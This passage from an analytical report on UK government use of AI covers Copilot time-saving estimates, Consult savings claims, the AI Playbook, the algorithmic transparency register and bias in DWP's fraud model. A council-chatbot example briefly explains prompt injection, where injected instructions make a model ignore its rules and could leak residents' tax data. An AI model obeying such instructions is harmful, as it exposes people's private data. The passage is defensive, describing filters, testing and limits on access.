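Even so, the diaries are consistent with the 26-minute figure. Multiplying the corrected saving for each kind of task by the number of times that task came up gives a little over 600 hours, or about two hours per diary, which is roughly 25 minutes a working day. But these are people's own estimates, and they come from a third of the licence holders. Only 30% of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day. For the whole group to average 25 minutes, each day's users would have had to save well over an hour each, on average.

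The department also watched six people work with Copilot and five without. The Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for the others, and produced better summaries. They also made slides faster, in about 11 minutes compared with 18, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. On data analysis they were both slower and less accurate. Eleven people are too few to settle anything, but the slides show what a survey like GDS's can miss. A user would truthfully have reported saving nearly eight minutes on a presentation that somebody then had to correct.

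The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive, and the colleagues they interviewed who did not have Copilot had noticed no improvement. This is only weak evidence against a productivity gain, because productivity was not a main aim of the study and the evaluators collected little data on it.

DWP surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of 2,535 staff without it, and estimated moderate gains in job satisfaction and in how staff rated the quality of their work. But Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* noted that DWP had not handed out licences at random or measured anyone beforehand. The users may therefore have differed from their colleagues from the start.

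### 75,000 days a year

In January 2025 a peer asked how many hours of work Humphrey would save. Vallance (2025), in *Civil Service*, replied two weeks later that the tools were prototypes still being evaluated. By May, DSIT had published an estimate for Consult in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. It said that the government runs 500 consultations a year and that the tool could help to save officials from around 75,000 days of analysis, work that costs £20 million in staffing.

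That works out at 150 days and £40,000 for each consultation, or about £267 a day. The daily rate is believable, because over 225 days it comes to £60,000, a reasonable cost for employing a mid-ranking official once pension and employer's tax are included. The cost per consultation is less certain, since London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* put it at about £100,000 when the tools were launched.

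The 150 days are harder to believe. In DSIT's test of November 2024, people took six hours to label 600 answers. At that pace, they could label more than 110,000 answers in 150 days, which is more than reviewers checked in Consult's biggest test and about nine times the maximum possible from the Scottish consultation. A few enormous consultations could raise the average. Officials also have to agree the themes and write the report, but Consult mainly sorts answers, so the more of the 150 days they spend on this other work, the less Consult can save.

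DSIT's figure also counts the whole present cost of analysis as a saving, although people still have to approve Consult's themes and check its sorting. The tool has not been used widely enough to save close to 75,000 days a year. i.AI had tried it on 26 live consultations by July 2026. If each had saved the full 150 days, the total would be 3,900 days, about 5% of the annual figure. Even the full £20 million would be less than 0.05% of the £45 billion.

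### From minutes to money

At DSIT's rate of £267 a day, saving 13 days a year is worth about £3,500 per official, far more than a licence costing a few hundred pounds. But the department spends less only if it leaves posts empty or uses less overtime and fewer contractors. About 17 people must each save 26 minutes a day to free the equivalent of one full-time post, and those 17 may all do different jobs.

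If no posts are cut, the benefit has to come from more or better work. GDS could not establish what staff had done with the time they saved. In interviews with the Department for Business and Trade, some staff said they had used it for more strategic work, while others had gone on training courses or taken a walk at lunchtime.

On 1 September 2025, in Clark's last week as minister, a peer said in the House of Lords that time savings "do not equate to productivity" and asked how the government would measure the return on £573 million of AI tools and consulting (*Civil Service*, 2025). The Lords minister agreed that saving time is not the same as productivity, and replied that the £573 million was a commitment for the next few years, not money already spent. The minister also said studies elsewhere suggested that about half of saved time goes on core tasks, a quarter on strategic and creative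 work, and a quarter on well-being. On those figures, saving 26 minutes would give about 13 minutes of extra core work.

Checking Copilot's output uses up some of the time it saves. In the Business and Trade diaries, 22% of respondents said they had caught Copilot presenting something false as fact. People reported spending less time on checking for about half of the emails they wrote with it, but more for 30% of presentations. Respondents to the GDS survey gave a single estimate of time saved, so their answers don't show whether they had allowed for time spent checking.

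In March 2026, nine months after ministers began quoting the 26-minute figure, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, wrote to the head of the Cabinet Office about it. In his House of Commons letter, *AI efficiencies* (2026), he called the figure "curiously specific" and asked two basic questions, how the government had calculated it and whether the benefits would outweigh the costs of licences, training, maintenance and cyber security.

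The Treasury's rules are stricter than those behind any of the three estimates. It counts an efficiency only when a department spends less for at least the same output, or gets more output for the same money. Departments achieved £9.2 billion of these efficiencies in 2025-26, along with £7.2 billion of other savings, according to HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026). The health department, which funds the NHS in England, accounted for more than two-thirds of the efficiencies, and DSIT for £12 million. The totals do not separate out savings from AI.

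Auditors have started to look at individual tools. In October 2026 the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* examined Justice Transcribe, which transcribes for probation officers, and presented it as a sign of opportunities to raise productivity. Large departments will have to report their efficiencies in their annual accounts from 2026-27. Reporting the savings and costs of AI separately in those accounts would be more useful than another survey.

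## The AI Playbook and the transparency register

DSIT relied mainly on guidance, called the AI Playbook, and published records to control the risks of AI in the public sector. The records follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a form on which a public body describes an algorithm that affects the public. Clark told MPs that DSIT did not need a new law to make public bodies open about their tools.

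Kyle launched the UK Government's AI Playbook on 10 February 2025. It replaced the Generative AI Framework of January 2024, a guide to language models and similar systems, and extended the advice to older kinds of AI such as image recognition. More than 50 DSIT experts worked on it and over 20 public bodies contributed, according to the Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025). The Playbook's acknowledgements also list several universities and four companies that sell AI to government: Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They include no group representing people who use public services, although Clark wrote in her foreword of a commitment to "learning from wider civil society".

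In the foreword, Clark repeated her main argument that AI lets government "deliver more with less". She promised that the Playbook would help public bodies understand what AI can and cannot do, and that the government would "continuously revise and improve" it. In August 2026, GOV.UK still showed the February 2025 text.

Its ten principles fall into four groups:

- Staff should know what AI is and where it fails, choose the right tool for the job (which may not be AI), and have the skills to use it.
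- They should use AI lawfully, ethically and securely.
- They should keep meaningful human control, and manage a tool from purchase to closure.
- They should be open and collaborative, involve purchasing colleagues from the start, and follow their own organisation's policies and checks.

The AI Playbook states under its first principle that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness", but this is out of date. Current models can reason through long and difficult problems, though they still make mistakes. An official who believes the Playbook may watch for clumsy errors when the greater danger is a well-argued answer that is wrong.

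### A council chatbot

Suppose a council wants a chatbot on its website to answer residents' questions about bins, council tax and housing repairs. Under the Playbook, the council should first find out what residents struggle with, then ask whether AI would help much more than existing methods. If most residents want to know their bin day, they can find it with a postcode search, which has no risk of hallucination.

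If the council still wants a chatbot, it should bring in its lawyers and data protection officer early. Residents will type in details of their health and their debts, so the council has to decide which details to keep and who can read them. The council should also test whether the chatbot works worse for some people, such as those who write in dialect or use a screen reader. It cannot blame the supplier for a bad answer, because under the Playbook responsibility "always rests with the public organisation".

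The Playbook's list of security threats includes prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model instructions that make it ignore its own rules. An attacker gains little from a council chatbot that can read only the council's public web pages, but one that can also look up council tax accounts might reveal a neighbour's arrears. The Playbook recommends security testing, filters for malicious requests and checks that answers do not leak data, though keeping the chatbot away from the accounts would be safer still.

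Human control is harder to arrange, because nobody can read each answer before the resident does. The Playbook accepts this for chatbots and asks for control at other stages: full testing before launch, regular checks afterwards, and a way for residents to report a bad answer and have a person review it. It also warns against fully automating significant decisions. The chatbot could therefore explain how to apply for a council tax discount, while an official decides who gets one. But if the chatbot wrongly tells someone they don't qualify, that person may never apply, which has the same effect as a refusal without an official ever seeing the case.

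The council should also label the chatbot's replies as automated, and the Playbook encourages it to publish an ATRS record.

### What is binding

The Playbook's use of "must" and "should" is a poor guide to what the law requires. Some of the "musts" restate existing law, such as the Equality Act, or security rules for central government. Another is that officials "must ensure that AI systems generate a positive impact on stakeholders and civil society", which no court could enforce. Seeking data protection advice is only a "should", although data protection law is binding.

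The council with the chatbot has to obey the law on data protection, equality, human rights and procurement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine it for misusing personal data, and residents can take it to court. The council could ignore the rest of the Playbook without penalty. A central department must also follow the ATRS and get internal approval for any public-facing technology that costs more than £100,000.

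### Clark's written answers

Clark usually mentioned the Playbook when MPs asked about the risks of AI. In an April 2025 reply about training, Clark said public services had the Playbook's guidance, 70 courses on the civil service's learning site and a scheme to train digital staff as machine learning engineers. A reader of GDS's launch post asked in the comments whether council staff, who are not civil servants, could take the courses too.

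In May an MP asked what stopped DSIT's officials from putting sensitive or classified information into AI tools. In her answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), Clark cited both the Playbook and the framework it had replaced three months earlier. Her one clear rule was that officials could enter material marked "official-sensitive" into tools that DSIT hosted, or that came from a supplier, such as Microsoft, with a secure data agreement. She gave no similar rule for secret material and referred only to officials' general training.

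The hardest question, in June, was about models whose output varies. A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, so it can give different answers to the same question. If officials use one to help assess applications, two people in identical circumstances could get different results. Clark replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025), that the courses taught staff to evaluate outputs critically, and that civil servants should apply human oversight and robust testing. An official who sees one application at a time will not catch this problem. Catching it requires running the same case through the tool many times and comparing the answers, a test Clark did not mention.

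### What the register covers

The government first published the ATRS in 2021 and made it compulsory for departments in February 2024. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out the details ten months later. The rule applies to departments and to their agencies that serve or deal with the public. It does not cover councils or police forces, though councils may publish records voluntarily. Police forces had submitted only two records when DSIT answered an information request about them in its *Response*.

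A public body has to record a tool on the register once the tool reaches the pilot stage, if it significantly influences decisions that affect people or deals with the public directly. This covers a system that scores benefit claims or one like Consult, but not civil servants' ad hoc use of Copilot to summarise meetings. The AI that officials use most often may therefore never appear on the register. It is also hard to decide which uses should be covered, since an official might ask Copilot to summarise the evidence just before deciding someone's case.

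The first part of each record describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public. The second, for journalists, campaigners and other specialists, covers who is accountable, which supplier was involved, how the tool fits into a decision, what data it uses and what could go wrong. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record after gathering the facts, according to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). A record describes a tool's design and expected risks, so it cannot replace the log of actual errors that Newton-Rex wanted for Humphrey.

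The exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials leave out whatever they could lawfully withhold if someone requested the full record. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing. This is reasonable for national security, but outsiders cannot tell a secret tool from one that a department has failed to record.

No law requires teams to publish a record, and the policy sets no fine for failing to do so. In February 2026 Murray told an MP that the government enforced the rule through its control of spending, because a team had to commit to publishing a record before it received money for a tool. The requirement is weaker under the UK Government's official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), where a team that declines to commit must explain why but is not automatically rejected.

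### Counting the records

In November 2024 Kyle admitted to the Guardian that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms. Whittaker quoted him in *How is AI being used in UK government?* and counted only nine records on the register before a batch of 14 arrived that December.

By 28 January 2025 the register held 33 records, 18 of them from central government. That day PublicTechnology asked Clark whether DSIT was having to push departments to comply. "I would not say there is a push," she replied. Kyle's account fits the evidence better, since departments had been under the rule for almost a year. Clark had told an MP two months earlier that the government was looking at ways of "encouraging and enforcing" it.

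The number of records then rose quickly, to 59 in early May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and to more than 70 in July, according to Clark. But in November, Murray told Parliament that there were "over 36". This figure probably came from an old subtotal, because GDS had written in May that it had recently published 26 records from central government and ten from devolved and local bodies, which makes 36.

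The register had 125 records by April 2026, according to the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI*. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an outside count based on GOV.UK pages, found 136 records from 73 public bodies by August. New records could explain the difference. DSIT and DWP, the welfare department, had published the most, with six each.

Nobody can say what share of the government's tools this represents, because there was no central tally, as Murray confirmed in February 2026. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March of that year. These records leave out the departments' agencies, any tool identified after March, and any that a department overlooked, so they cannot give the "full picture" of central government that the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*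 says they give.

Clark told PublicTechnology that "we need the public to understand and trust the use of AI". Understanding does not always lead to trust, and someone who learns that a tool is unfair ought to trust it less. GDS has since examined whether the records increase understanding or trust, but its March 2026 account of the work gives no results.

### Explaining decisions to the people affected

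*Securing meaningful transparency of public sector use of AI* (2024), a report by the legal charity Public Law Project, compared the rules in Canada, the European Union, France, Japan and the United States. It recommended that public bodies tell people whenever an automated tool has made or supported a decision about them, and explain the tool's part in it without waiting for a request. It also called for a legal duty to publish ATRS records. By then the charity had found more than fifty automated tools, mostly through slow research and freedom of information requests, while the official register had nine records.

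In November 2024 an MP asked the government about the proposal for explanations. Clark replied that legislation was not necessary "at this time" because departments were making faster progress with the ATRS (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). She added that Article 22 of the UK's data protection law already protected people from "solely automated" decisions with serious effects. The article gave them the right to learn of such a decision, contest it and have a person intervene.

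Clark's reply does not answer the MP's question. An ATRS record describes a tool in general, so people cannot learn from it why their own application failed. Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone, but the MP had also asked about decisions that a machine supports. Clark mentioned people's wider right to see data about themselves, but they can only use it if they know there is something to ask for.

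In a joint statement that the Public Law Project organised in 2023, campaigners asked for a duty to inform people only where a decision had a legal or similarly significant effect. That limit addresses an objection Clark could have raised about cost, since officials would not have to send an explanation each time they used Copilot to tidy up a letter.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a bill to make impact assessments and transparency standards compulsory for public bodies' automated systems. The government thought the bill unnecessary. Jones (2025), a DSIT minister in the Lords, called the existing ATRS policy "sufficient to deliver meaningful transparency" in a letter titled *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill*. The minister also confirmed that the government was changing Article 22 to allow more solely automated decisions.

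### The welfare department's fraud model

DWP's machine learning model for detecting fraud is an example of what the reply left out. People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. The model picks out the requests that look most like fraud, and an official decides whether to pay them.

DWP had refused freedom of information requests for details of its automation, and its annual accounts gave campaigners their first confirmation that it was using machine learning in this way, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. The charity later obtained an internal analysis from February 2024, which showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals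 bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. The department promised to publish its bias analysis only after the Public Accounts Committee criticised the department, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

The published version, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how often the model flags each group with how often officials then refuse the flagged requests. The model flagged some older age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, but officials refused a smaller share of the older groups' flagged requests. If, for example, officials refused 30 of every 100 flagged requests from the younger group and 20 of every 100 from an older one, 70 younger people and 80 older people would have waited unnecessarily. Together, the higher flagging rate and lower refusal rate are good evidence that the model treats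 these older groups unfairly.

The result for nationality is harder to interpret. The model flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, but officials refused about the same share of flagged requests from both groups. A real difference in fraud could produce that pattern, but so could officials being more willing to refuse foreign nationals, because their refusals are the only measure of whether the model was right. The analysis does not cover ethnicity because too few of the flagged claimants had answered the equality questions.

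DWP promised to retrain the model but had "minimal concerns" about discrimination. It reported that the model was about three times better at finding fraud than random checks, and that legitimate claimants the model flagged typically waited one extra day. Officials also receive some randomly chosen requests and are not told which ones the model picked. The legal campaign group Foxglove, in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, accepted that the risk score did not appear to control officials' decisions, but argued that DWP should have published the facts before introducing the algorithm.

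These safeguards protect people from a biased refusal, but not from a biased choice of whom to check. They also make it harder to get an explanation. Because an official makes the decision, Article 22 gives the claimant no right to be told about the model, and the official could not tell them about it either.

The position may still change. Mondaq's *AI and public law* reports that the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, has announced a project on automated decisions in the public sector. In April 2026 Murray told a Commons committee that the ICO would have to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), the code will not be binding and will explain existing duties without adding new ones.

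### The letter on AI literacy

Openness is of little use to people who cannot understand what the government publishes. In July 2025 a group of 70 academics, campaigners and community members asked ministers to pay for "critical" AI literacy for everyone, meaning the ability to question AI as well as use it. They were responding to a new government skills drive, which focused on technical skills and work with industry (Davies, 2025, *Open Letter to the UK Government*).

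Clark (2025) replied on 28 August. She agreed that "public trust in AI depends on sustained engagement and understanding", and that people needed more than technical training. But the first programmes she listed were scholarships and conversion courses for people who want to work in AI. She also wrote that DSIT was exploring how to expand independent learning schemes, and that officials would arrange a meeting with the campaigners.

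Clark left office ten days later. Davies (2026) wrote in *Digital Skills* that the campaigners had chased DSIT but that the meeting never took place. The government launched its AI Skills Hub in January 2026, and Davies was dismayed at how far it fell short of what the campaigners had asked for.
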